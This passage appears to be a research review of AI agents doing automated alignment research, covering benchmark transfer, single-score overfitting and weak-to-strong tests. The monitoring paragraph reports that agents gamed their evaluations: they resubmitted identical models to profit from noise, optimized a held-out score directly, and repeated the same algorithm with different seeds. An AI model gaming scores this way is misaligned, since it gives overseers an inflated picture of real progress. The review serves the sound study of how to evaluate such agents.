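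For all ten behaviors, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also improved Petri scores for almost every behavior and conversation length. These checks are a much better safeguard than the April study had on its chat task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Petri is still only a proxy for how models behave in real use.

The follow-up also measured what can go wrong when agents optimize a single score. One team worked on a single benchmark for malicious instructions and closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same behavior, its method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. The April agents had also worked on one task, but their best idea transferred far better.

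Higher-ranked methods didn't always produce better behavior either. For deception, the top-ranked method scored 5.7 on Petri's 10-point scale, where lower is better, while a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. If the April search followed the same pattern, the final gains on the way to 0.97 would be the least likely to hold up on new data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their top score is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy results.

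Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar behavior in runs by another group, at Arcadia Impact. One agent gave up on the public measure and optimized the held-out score directly, and another made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to benefit from noise. In a comment on that post, a reader reports telling Claude that its true goal was performance on a separate hidden test set, but its last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different random seeds. A sealed test set can't stop agents from trying to exploit noise, but it keeps the noise out of the final result.

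Chen and colleagues also tested a designer weaker than the model it was improving. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, while the released model closed 72%. This reverses the relationship in the April study, but the two models differed only slightly in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The agents also used Petri to guide this search, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same measure and lacks the independent test the main experiments had.

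*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used an even stricter outside test. After repeated rounds of automated improvement, it tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose which versions to keep. The gains carried over, and some of the largest were on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search. The same kind of test would work for weak-to-strong methods. Anthropic has released the code and data for the April study, but no outside team appears to have published a rerun.

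### Verdict

The PGR of 0.97 on chat has not been tested as a measure of weak supervision. The agents could get test-set scores as often as they wanted, and nobody has reported a final evaluation on chat data they couldn't get scores on. The transfer results make it unlikely that the whole gain came from exploiting the test set.

The agents' best idea appears to beat the human-tuned baselines on mathematics and, by a smaller margin, on programming. This inference rests on the reported transfer tests and assumes that retuning and the known shortcuts explain only a small part of the scores. The agents' second idea does not beat the baselines on programming. Whether agents are better than people at inventing such methods is untested, because the people only tuned existing ones.

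The benefit for production models is also largely untested. Wen and colleagues tested one method in one trial and found no measurable gain, but they tried only a simple way of reading the model's preferences. No one has published a trial of the top-scoring method at that scale.
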